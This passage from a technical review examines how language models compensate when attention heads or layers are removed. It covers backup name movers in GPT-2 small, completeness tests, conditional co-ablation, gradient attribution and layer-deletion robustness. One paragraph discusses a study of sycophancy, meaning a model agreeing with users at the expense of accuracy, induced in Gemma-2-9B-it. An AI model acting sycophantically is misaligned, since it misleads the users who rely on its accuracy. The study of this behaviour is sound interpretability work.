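Wang and colleagues therefore added a requirement they call completeness. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference and $F(C)$ that of the circuit running on its own. The circuit is complete if

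$$\left|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\right|$$

is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, where $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ are the circuit and the model without those heads. The usual check, which they call faithfulness, covers only the case where $K$ is empty.

Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for producing "Mary" and needs only one of them. A circuit that contains just the first mechanism matches the intact model perfectly. But if we remove that mechanism from both, the model still answers correctly while the circuit has nothing left, so the gap in their performance is as large as it could be.

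Wang and colleagues found nearly the same situation in GPT-2 small. They built a simpler circuit from the name movers and the heads that direct their attention, without backups or negative name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46, so the simpler circuit looks better on faithfulness alone. But when the name movers are removed, the full model keeps 95% of its logit difference, about 3.4, while the simpler circuit has no dedicated head left to copy a name to the output.

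The 26-head circuit does better but isn't complete either. Checking every $K$ would take about 67 million comparisons, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built up one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The gaps were small for the random sets and whole classes, but building sets one head at a time produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This method found similarly large gaps for the simpler circuit. The worst sets usually mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

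Gong and colleagues use a narrower test. They remove only the name movers, and compare how much the circuit and the full model lose:

$$D(C) = \left|\left[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)\right] - \left[F(C) - F(C \setminus S)\right]\right|$$

This measure compares losses, so a circuit that scores too low by the same amount before and after the removal still gets a perfect result. The gap was 0.47 for the primary circuit and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding random heads to the primary circuit did not reduce the gap (0.50). The documented circuit therefore closes only about a third of the primary circuit's gap, even for the removal that led to the discovery of the backups.

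Putting every head in the circuit would satisfy completeness, so Wang and colleagues also require that, for each head $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ after $K$ noticeably changes the result. A backup can therefore count as part of the circuit even if removing it from the intact model does almost nothing. Every head met this requirement, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, but the backups had the smallest effects.

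### Are the backups a reserve?

Rushing and Nanda give two reasons to doubt that backup heads exist to stand in for the name movers, despite what the term "backup" suggests. One is that they saw these heads move names in the intact model on more general text. The heads therefore have a regular use, but happen to do little of it on the indirect object prompts.

In the other experiment, they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read. The backups then moved names on the indirect object task as well. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs to be moved. The name movers usually come earlier, and once they have copied the name, their output cancels the signal for later heads. Removing the name movers leaves the signal in place, so the backups respond to it.

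The observation on general text is better evidence against a dedicated reserve than the result of giving the backups the earlier input. That input lacks everything that the name movers and the layers in between have written, which Rushing and Nanda note is equivalent to zero-ablating those components. The same result would therefore be expected if the backups simply responded to missing name movers. Rushing and Nanda give no figures for either observation, so it is hard to say how often the backups move names on ordinary text or whether all eight do.

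The weights support the idea that the name movers inhibit the backups. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) combined the name movers' output weights with the query and key weights of later heads. They found that when a name mover copies a name, the backups attend less to that name. Removing the name movers removes this effect, so the backups attend to the name more and copy it, which raises its logit. The backups seem to respond to something other than the copied name itself. When McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary" and passed the change on to the backups' queries, most backups contributed about as much as before. The relevant information must be elsewhere in the output. This would be consistent with a signal that the name has already been moved, but nobody has identified one.

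A head with just one purpose would also be unusual in this model. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated, based on qualitative judgements, that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) found from the weights that the three name movers and the two negative name movers can each perform many operations besides copying or suppressing names. If these primary heads are not specialised, there is little reason to expect the backup heads to be.

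Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that an ablation doesn't switch anything on. They write a later component's contribution to the answer as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much of the earlier components' signal for the right answer remains. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when nothing distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one, and −1 when the signal favours the wrong answer. $\text{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are constants. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the earlier signal reduces the component's contribution, so the contribution rises as the signal weakens. Head 10.6 is an example, although Ahmad and colleagues measure contributions by patching rather than by direct effect. If removing the name movers brings $\lambda$ to 0, the rise in the head's contribution from 0.07 to 0.21 gives $\text{own}_r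 = 0.21$ and $\gamma_r = -0.14$. The head should then contribute 0.14 when the signal is at half strength.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule mainly on four larger models judging whether statements were true or false, but they also applied it to the indirect object circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven had a negative $\gamma_r$.

An experiment by Gong and colleagues supports the same conclusion, even though they describe the backups as dormant heads that wake up. They reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps rather than all at once. The backups' outputs grew by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%, almost exactly in proportion to the reduction. If the backups switched on only after a serious failure, one would expect little change at first and then a jump. However, these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts,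 so they could hide sudden changes at different points. Curves for individual heads on individual prompts would show whether any of the backups has a threshold.

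## Finding dormant backup heads by removing heads together

The way Wang and colleagues came across the backup name movers suggests a general method of removing a known set of heads, then looking for others that matter more than before. This method takes extra runs and requires knowing which heads to remove, so it is only worthwhile if measurements on the intact model would miss the backups.

### Why the intact model can hide a backup

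Gong and colleagues show that they can, using an invented model with a primary path, a backup head $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$:

$$\text{output} = \text{base} + \left[q + (1-q)\,b\right] w$$

Here $q$ is 1 when the primary path is working and 0 when it is gone. The backup's activation $b$ is 1 normally and 0 after ablation, and $w$ is the push towards the right answer. The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula. With a base of 0.5 and $w = 3$, reading the output as a logit difference, the results are:

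| | Primary path on ($q=1$) | Primary path off ($q=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads present | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Irrelevant head ablated | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Backup ablated | 3.5 | 0.5 |

While the primary path is on, the factor $(1-q)$ multiplies the backup's activation by zero, so ablating the backup changes nothing. The derivative of the output with respect to $b$, $(1-q)w$, is also zero. Any score based only on a head's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model must therefore be the same for the backup and the irrelevant head. Once the primary path is off, ablating the backup removes the full 3 points.

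The primary path is just as hard to find by ablation, since removing it alone also leaves the output at 3.5.

Attention patterns, weights and correlations between heads, which the argument doesn't cover, might still reveal the backup in an intact model. Real backups, such as those in GPT-2 small, are also less dormant than the toy model's. The toy backup always writes the same output, which has no effect on the rest of the model while $q = 1$, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small change what the backups write.

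### Gradient methods adjusted for self-repair

Testing every component with its own run is slow in large models. A 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, by multiplying the change in a component's output between two prompts, $x$ and $x'$, by the gradient of the score $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\hat I(n) = \left(n(x') - n(x)\right)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

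This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examines when the estimate misses important components. One cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and the response of later components. Suppose replacing a head's output has a direct effect of −3.0 and later layers respond with +2.8, for a total effect of −0.2. If the linear approximation overstates the response by about 7%, the two parts cancel and the estimated effect is zero.

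Their remedy, GradDrop, runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and one of them produces the whole response. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 3.0, while the other 11 passes give about zero. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, one less than the number of layers, so the head gets a score of 0.27 and stays in the ranking.

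In a 12-billion-parameter model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if cancellation had hidden them. The third had no direct effect, so it must have been hidden in some other way. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation varied from prompt to prompt.

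GradDrop can identify a primary head even when later heads compensate for its loss, but it can't activate a dormant backup. It changes only the backward pass, so in the toy model $q$ stays at 1 and the backup's gradient stays at zero.

Kramár and colleagues also propose a check for missed components. They patch random subsets of components and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This removes components together, but rarely in the combination needed to reveal a backup. If each component is included with probability 0.1, only one subset in a thousand contains all three name movers, so a backup that mattered only when all three were gone would barely affect the average.

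### Joint effects larger and smaller than the sum

Backups become visible when one compares the damage from removing heads separately with the damage from removing them together. *Rethinking circuit completeness in language models* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) names three kinds of combination after logic gates. With invented numbers for two heads that support an answer worth 3 points, ablation would give:

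| Gate | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Joint loss compared with the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either head is enough) | 0 | 0 | 3 | Larger |
| ADDER (each adds its share) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Equal |
| AND (both are needed) | 3 | 3 | 3 | Smaller |

A primary head and its backup resemble an OR gate. The name movers and their backups fit this pattern, since removing both groups together causes a loss well above the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

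According to Gong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues show that standard circuit searches can miss OR-like paths, which Chen and colleagues recover by combining noising with denoising. Denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run, should work well for two heads that both always write the answer. A backup head that writes little while the primary heads are working is harder to find this way, because its clean activation contains little to restore.

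The same redundancy that makes the joint loss larger than the sum of the individual losses makes the joint gain under denoising smaller than the sum of the individual gains. For example, restoring either A or B alone gains 3 points, and restoring both still gains only 3.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) seem to reverse this reasoning in *Gotta Catch them all*, a study of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They used system prompts to make the model agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Of 96 heads in six layers, 26 disrupted the warm kind of agreement more than the other two when ablated. For some pairs of these heads, ablating both did little more damage than ablating one, and they conclude that the heads compensate for one another.

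If two heads backed each other up, ablating one would do little damage because the other would take over, and ablating both would do much more. A second ablation that adds little damage points instead to an AND gate or to a chain in which one head depends on what the other writes, though it could also mean that the second head matters little.

Another pair in the same study, heads 22.9 and 22.3, looks more like a head and its backup. Ablating both was much more disruptive than ablating either alone, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that the heads do complementary work. But removing two independent heads would also do more damage than removing either one, so evidence of a backup would require a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects. The two heads are in the same layer, so neither can adjust its output within one forward pass when the other is removed. They could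 still be redundant if later layers need only one of their outputs.

The measure of damage can also make heads seem to interact when they don't. When Jain and colleagues ablated directions in the residual stream, they measured disruption by the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after, which grows roughly with the square of a small change. If they used it for heads too, two heads that push the logits equally far in the same direction could appear to do four times as much damage together as either does alone, even without interacting. One way to test whether one head backs up another is to remove the first and check whether the effect of ablating the second grows.

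### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues run that test for every head in a model. They call the method conditional co-ablation:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers. The method does not find this set, so the researcher has to supply it.
2. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
3. Ablate one candidate head $u$ and record the change in the logits, $\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}$.
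4. Ablate the whole primary set in a fresh run and record the logits, $z_S$.
5. Ablate $u$ as well and record the further change, $\delta z_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$.
6. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}\left(\delta z_{u|S}\right) - \mathcal{E}\left(\delta z_u\right)$$

An irrelevant head scores zero, and so does a head that is equally important in both conditions. A dormant backup gets a positive score. The method needs two runs per candidate and one for the primary set, so the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small require 283 runs in addition to the intact run. On one GPU, with 48 prompts, the method took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

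The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_i$ and averaged over prompts:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i p_i \left(v_i - \bar v\right)^2\right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

If an ablation lowers only the logit of "Mary", by 1, and "Mary" has a probability of 0.5, the change has a size of 0.25. The same change to a word with a probability of 0.1 has a size of 0.09. Lowering every logit by 1 has a size of zero because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

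The measure can be computed without the right answer, so it is easy to apply to new tasks. But it does not depend on the direction of a change, so a head that starts to hurt the answer can score as highly as one that starts to help. A head that switches from lowering "Mary" to raising it by the same amount may score zero. The negative name mover 10.7 changed direction in this way after Wang and colleagues' ablation. The score also mostly reflects changes unrelated to the choice between the two names. For every documented backup, less than 1% of the measured effect lay along the difference between "Mary" and "John".

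With several primary heads, a backup may depend on combinations of them. The interaction between two heads is their joint effect minus their separate effects, and a three-way interaction is whatever remains after also subtracting the interactions between pairs. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect is the sum of all its interactions with members of the primary set. For $S = \{s_1, s_2\}$,

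$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = I_{u,s_1} + I_{u,s_2} + I_{u,s_1,s_2}$$

Suppose any one of the heads $s_1$, $s_2$ and $u$ is enough to supply the answer. Removing one or two of them has no effect, but removing all three lowers the score by 3 points. The pairwise interactions are then zero, and the three-way interaction is 3. A search through pairs would find nothing, but removing $u$ has a visible effect once $s_1$ and $s_2$ are both removed.

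The identity follows from the definition of an interaction, so it holds for any model and any set of heads. The change in effect therefore includes every interaction, though positive and negative interactions may cancel.

Interactions also complicate ordinary activation patching. As Gong and colleagues summarise it, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured for a single component can include its interactions with others. In the toy model, the backup has no single effect, because ablating it lowers the score by 0 or 3 points depending on the primary path.

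### Recovering the documented backups

Gong and colleagues tested the score on the indirect object task, using Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup name movers as the correct answers. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random ranking gives 0.5. The table compares three ways of estimating a head's effect, each measured in the intact model, after removing the name movers, and as the difference between the two.

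| Estimate of a head's effect | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

(Versions of the paper differ on the best intact-model baseline and on the completeness results; the figures here are from the third version.)

Subtracting a head's effect in the intact model matters much more than how that effect is estimated. Heads that were already important still rank highly after the name movers are removed, and the subtraction moves them down. Gradients do nearly as well as ablation when they are taken in both conditions, so their poor result on the intact model was mostly due to measuring them only there. The higher-order interactions added little in practice. A score that used only pairwise interactions reached 0.927,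 although it needed 567 runs.

Subtracting the two effect sizes gives an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and about six of the top 20. Dividing the effect sizes instead gives an AUC of 0.984 and puts all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues still prefer subtraction because division is unstable for heads with almost no effect in the intact model and lacks subtraction's exact link to interactions.

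The backups found by division include heads 9.0 and 9.7, the two whose outputs can't change when the name movers are removed. A head's ablation effect can therefore grow even when the head does nothing different, possibly because later components depend more on what it was already writing.

The answer key also favours this kind of method, since Wang and colleagues compiled it by removing the same three name movers. A score that tracks the rise in each head's direct contribution, which is close to how they identified the backups, reaches 0.971. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second key from the intact model alone. They collected heads that attend to "Mary" and whose weights copy names. The three with the largest direct contributions, which they took as primary heads, were the three known name movers. They listed five heads with weak contributions as the new backups, and three of these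 five were also on the old list. Conditional co-ablation reached an AUC of 0.983 on the new list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

Five heads are a small test, but the result makes it unlikely that the method merely reproduces how the original list was made. It also shows that one can learn more from the intact model than the toy model suggests. Ranking heads by their attention to "Mary" reaches 0.96 on the original list, though this requires knowing where a name mover should attend. Ranking them by how closely the strength of their output follows that of the name movers across prompts reaches 0.93. Gong and colleagues connect this co-activation approach with *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Yongzhong Xu, 2026), and object that it finds heads that are active together without testing what happens when some of them fail.

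Conditional co-ablation depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of about 0.40, below chance. Removing the S-inhibition heads gave 0.688, and removing the induction heads gave 0.359. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, but removing only one of the name movers still gave 0.94. It is therefore safer to start from an incomplete primary set than from one that includes wrong heads.

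The AUC changed little in other checks. It was between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean and resample ablation, and 0.909 when the ranking included only heads in the last three layers, where all the backups are. It rose to 0.983 when the researchers held the normalisation scale fixed, so rescaling does not create the signal.

### Do the selected heads carry the repair?

A method could match the list of backups without finding the heads that preserve the answer. Gong and colleagues therefore took the top eight heads from each of several rankings and tested each set in three ways. They repeated the freezing test, which stops the selected heads from responding to the loss of the name movers. They added the heads to the circuit without backups and measured the remaining completeness gap. Finally, they removed the heads along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit differences with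 those from removing the name movers and the documented backups.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Loss when frozen | Completeness gap | Distance from the documented removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Ablation effect after removal only | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 1.79 |
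| GradDrop, intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

Freezing the heads that conditional co-ablation selected causes a loss of 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups. The model clearly relies on the selected heads' response. But freezing the GradDrop heads causes a loss of 1.36, even though none of them is a documented backup, and freezing the co-activation heads causes a loss of 1.97. Gong and colleagues say that the size of this loss shouldn't decide which selection is best. That is hard to reconcile with their tests on other circuits, where they define the repair a head carries as the loss from freezing it. By that definition, the heads selected by GradDrop and co-activation carry more of the repair than those selected by conditional co-ablation.

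Conditional co-ablation halves the completeness gap of the circuit without backups, from 0.47 to 0.24, and does better than the documented list. But the simpler score, which skips the subtraction and ranks heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, reduces the gap further, to 0.18. Gong and colleagues argue that this score picks heads with large effects in general, which can match the size of the full model's loss without being the right heads. The other columns support them, since the score selects only one documented backup and freezing its selection has almost no effect.

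They also rely on the last column, where conditional co-ablation comes closest to the documented removal. Its distance of 0.99 is still large for a logit difference that averages 2.57 in the intact model, and only 0.25 smaller than for random heads (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34). The match is better across the whole vocabulary, with a KL divergence of 0.17 from the documented removal, compared with 0.47 for random heads. However, this test depends on the documented list being the right target. In the completeness test, which doesn't depend on that, the list does worse than both scores that use the damaged model.

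The evidence that conditional co-ablation finds heads like the documented backups is therefore stronger than the evidence that it finds the set of heads that best explains the model's recovery.

### Other circuits and models

No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard for wider tests. They removed four kinds of primary heads in turn: name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads. They froze each remaining head to measure the repair it carried, then compared the resulting ranking with that of conditional co-ablation on separate prompts. Three templates for each kind gave 12 comparisons.

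The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12, but the mean was only 0.123 (95% interval 0.047 to 0.201). It averaged about 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. A mean correlation of 0.123 is too weak to identify which individual heads perform the repair.

Part of the weakness may come from the test. Only heads in layers 10 and 11 can respond to the loss of the name movers, so 118 of the 141 candidates should have a repair of zero. With that many ties, even a score that ranked the remaining heads perfectly could not exceed a correlation of about 0.64. Still, the result for name movers is far below that limit. Gong and colleagues report no results for other scoring methods on this test, so it also doesn't show that conditional co-ablation predicts repair better than simpler methods.

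The last experiment covers eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each, the researchers took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and used several methods to choose ten more heads. They then removed all 14 and measured the drop in the log-probability of tokens in a repeated random sequence. The table gives this drop divided by the drop when the ten extra heads were chosen at random.

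| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation, intact model | GradDrop, intact model | Next ten induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.91 |
| Pythia 410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 | 6.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 | 3.68 |
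| OLMo 2 7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 3.52 | 4.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beats random selection in all eight models, as does every other method in the table. Averaged over model families, it scores 6.70 and GradDrop 6.86. The Qwen model strongly influences these averages. Without Qwen, conditional co-ablation averages 3.55 and single ablation 4.41, so measuring the heads one at a time in the intact model does at least as well.

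This test also measures total damage, so a head that the intact model needs for copying counts as a good choice even if it becomes no more important when the induction heads are removed. Gong and colleagues had warned against judging a selection by the damage it does, based on their results in GPT-2 small. Removing the GradDrop heads with the name movers cut accuracy on the indirect object task to 18%, compared with 71% after removing the documented backups, even though GradDrop had found none of those backups. The cross-model results therefore show that the method selects heads that matter for copying, but not that those heads are backups.

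## How far predictions recover across prompts, models and kinds of damage

When researchers remove the three name movers from GPT-2 small, the logit difference falls by only 5% to 11%. That result comes from one task in one small model, on prompts made from templates. Other researchers have measured recovery on factual statements, ordinary text and exam questions, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. They have also removed a whole attention layer, deleted or reordered entire layers, and garbled the prompt while leaving the network intact.

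### Removing an attention layer

McGrath and colleagues used a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts were unfinished factual statements such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They resample-ablated whole attention layers at the final token and averaged over 15 replacement prompts. Their score was the logit of the intact model's top token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

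In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer. The other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, now lowered it less. They named the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admit that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows and the answer still ends up weaker on average.

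They had picked examples in which the ablated layer had a large direct effect, so they went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. For an ablated attention layer $k$, they added up the changes in the direct effects of everything that runs after it:

$$CE_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L} \Delta DE(a_l) + \sum_{l=k}^{L} \Delta DE(m_l)$$

Here $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $l$, $L$ is the last layer, and $\Delta DE$ is the direct effect after the ablation minus the direct effect before it. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in layer $k$ runs after the attention.

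In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, this compensation restored about 70% of the loss. If an attention layer had contributed 2.0 to the answer's logit, later layers would make up about 1.4 after its removal. McGrath and colleagues fitted a line relating compensation to the lost direct effect, and its slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13. These ablations therefore still lowered the answer's logit, but by much less than the direct effects they removed.

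The fit was closest at layer 23, where the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The size of the loss closely predicted the size of the compensation there, but the 92% does not measure how much of the loss was recovered. If later layers had restored exactly a tenth of the loss on every prompt, the direct effect would have explained 100% of the variance.

The 92% figure is also poor evidence for backup heads. At layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the answer's logit less than before the ablation. Changes in later attention layers mattered more when the ablated layer was earlier in the model.

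This affects what a recovery of 70% means. With invented numbers, suppose that an attention layer contributes 2.0 to the answer and that one later component responds to its removal:

| | Later component cancels part of the output | Later component is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 |
| Attention layer removed | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1.4 = 1.4 |
| Change in the logit | −0.6 | −0.6 |
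| Compensation | 1.4 (70%) | 1.4 (70%) |

The compensation is the same in both columns, but only the backup preserves support for the answer. In the other column, the two components together supplied 0.6 before the ablation and nothing after it. The 70% reported by McGrath and colleagues includes both kinds of response.

This kind of compensation is hard to measure when the ablated layer is very early or very late. Ablating an early layer does a lot of damage, but the layer's direct effect is close to zero, so there is almost nothing to compare the response with. After a very late layer, few components remain to respond. The score also covers only the answer's logit. McGrath and colleagues note that the attention layer whose effect grows might also replace information that other layers would have used, and that testing this would require removing several layers together.

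### Removing single heads from ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is a large intervention, and factual statements are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time while models processed passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They used a million tokens for GPT-2 small, GPT-2 Medium and the Pythia models, and smaller samples for the other models, including Llama 7B. Their score was the logit of the token that came next in the passage.

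They define self-repair as the change in this logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta DE_h$$

They used resample ablation with unrelated passages, so $\Delta DE_h$ is roughly the head's original direct effect with the sign reversed. For their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 and a loss of 0.2, this gives $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Other changes in the logit would lead to different readings for the same head:

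| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened after the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse without the head |
| −0.5 | 0 | Later components made no net difference |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | They made up part of the loss |
| 0 | 0.5 | They made up all of it |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | They overshot |

Rushing and Nanda call the first case downstream breakage rather than self-repair. For a head that normally lowers the correct token's logit, the signs are reversed, so repair means the logit rises less than expected.

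In all the model families tested, ablating a head in the later layers often changed the correct token's logit less than the head's direct effect predicted. Repair therefore doesn't depend on special prompts or on removing a whole layer. It was usually incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the logit on average.

#### Why only the top 2% of tokens

Most heads contribute little on most tokens. A name mover, for instance, has nothing to copy when the next word is "the". Changes in the logit on such tokens are largely noise, and they would dominate an average over all one million tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore averaged each head's self-repair over only the 20,000 tokens (2%) where its direct effect was highest.

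As Rushing and Nanda point out, if one head strongly promotes the correct token, other components probably promote it too, so this selection may favor tokens with unusually many sources of support. The averages describe repair on tokens where a head contributes strongly, and repair could be weaker where it contributes only modestly.

#### Variation between tokens

Even on tokens where a head matters, the amount of repair is hard to predict. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia 410M. On average, later components made up for the loss of heads 22.11 and 20.6, but the amount of repair varied widely from token to token. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Head 20.14 often had a substantial direct effect, so later components may have repaired its loss almost completely.

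McGrath and colleagues had found a weak relation between direct effects and ablation effects when they removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that the relation was weak because the intervention was so large, and hoped that ablating single heads would give cleaner results, but it did not. They conclude that a rule such as "later components repair 70% of every late head's direct effect" is false. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70% is an average over prompts for middle layers, so we can't use it to estimate how much of a particular prediction will survive.

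When Rushing and Nanda removed a head that had been supporting the correct token, the repair was sometimes larger than the head's direct effect, so the token's logit rose. They describe this as an improvement in performance, but a higher logit alone doesn't establish that. If the correct token's logit rises from 8.0 to 8.1 while a competitor's rises from 7.5 to 7.9, the correct token becomes less likely relative to the competitor, because its lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.2. The change in the correct token's log-probability would show whether the prediction improved.

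Overshooting also makes percentages unreliable. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 and the self-repair is 0.10, the repair is 1,000% of the loss, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100 for one analysis, but capping makes the average ambiguous. A capped average of 40% could mean that every token recovers 40%, or that 40% of tokens recover completely and the rest not at all. Rushing and Nanda report their main results in logits instead.

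#### Heads without a direct effect

The definition works poorly for heads that support the answer only through other heads. For example, a duplicate-token head in the indirect object task has no direct effect on the answer. Ablating it could lower the logit by 0.2 even if later heads had prevented a much larger drop. The formula would then give a self-repair of −0.2, which counts as breakage. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this limit and say it is unclear how far their findings apply to such heads. They also mention, without giving figures, that previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired.

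They are more optimistic about searches for circuits, because a few components usually matter much more than the rest. A head can therefore lose much of its apparent effect to self-repair and still stand out. If the amount of repair differs between heads, a search could wrongly include or exclude some of them, especially those close to the cut-off.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, disturbed much larger parts of the model. They deleted one layer at a time, including its attention heads and MLP, so the residual stream passed straight to the next layer. In a separate experiment, they swapped two adjacent layers. They tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models on a million tokens from the Pile, with no retraining.

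Models with a layer deleted or swapped kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. Lad and colleagues compared each altered model's top token with the intact model's choice, so a shared error counts as a preserved prediction. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic. The models then spread their predictions over many tokens rather than getting stuck on one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

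The middle layers were robust to both swapping and deletion, and swapping did less harm. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations give nearly the same result in either order. This is plausible in a residual network because if two neighbouring layers read mostly what earlier layers wrote and add their outputs to the same stream, their order matters little.

Models with more layers were also more robust, but this comparison isn't quite fair. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers, while Pythia 1.4B has nearly as many in 24, so deleting one layer removes roughly twice as large a share of the Pythia model. Lad and colleagues suggest this as one reason for GPT-2's greater robustness. The other reason they suggest is that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

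Self-repair is one possible explanation for these results, but the experiment does not test it. Lad and colleagues mainly credit the residual connections, which let many short paths through the network contribute to the same prediction. Deleting a layer from such a model could leave the prediction unchanged even if no later layer changed its contribution. For example, if 24 layers each add 0.5 to the correct token's lead over its closest competitor, the lead is 12. Deleting one layer reduces it to 11.5, and the prediction stays the same. Testing for self-repair requires comparing the remaining layers' contributions before and after the deletion, as McGrath and colleagues did.

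#### Later tests in larger models

Recent models can also lose a layer with little harm to their predictions, but the choice of layer matters. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) deleted layers from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better. The table shows how much perplexity rose under each of two methods for choosing the layers.

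| Layers deleted | Chosen by a swap test | Chosen by similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| Three | 10.2% | 24.3% |

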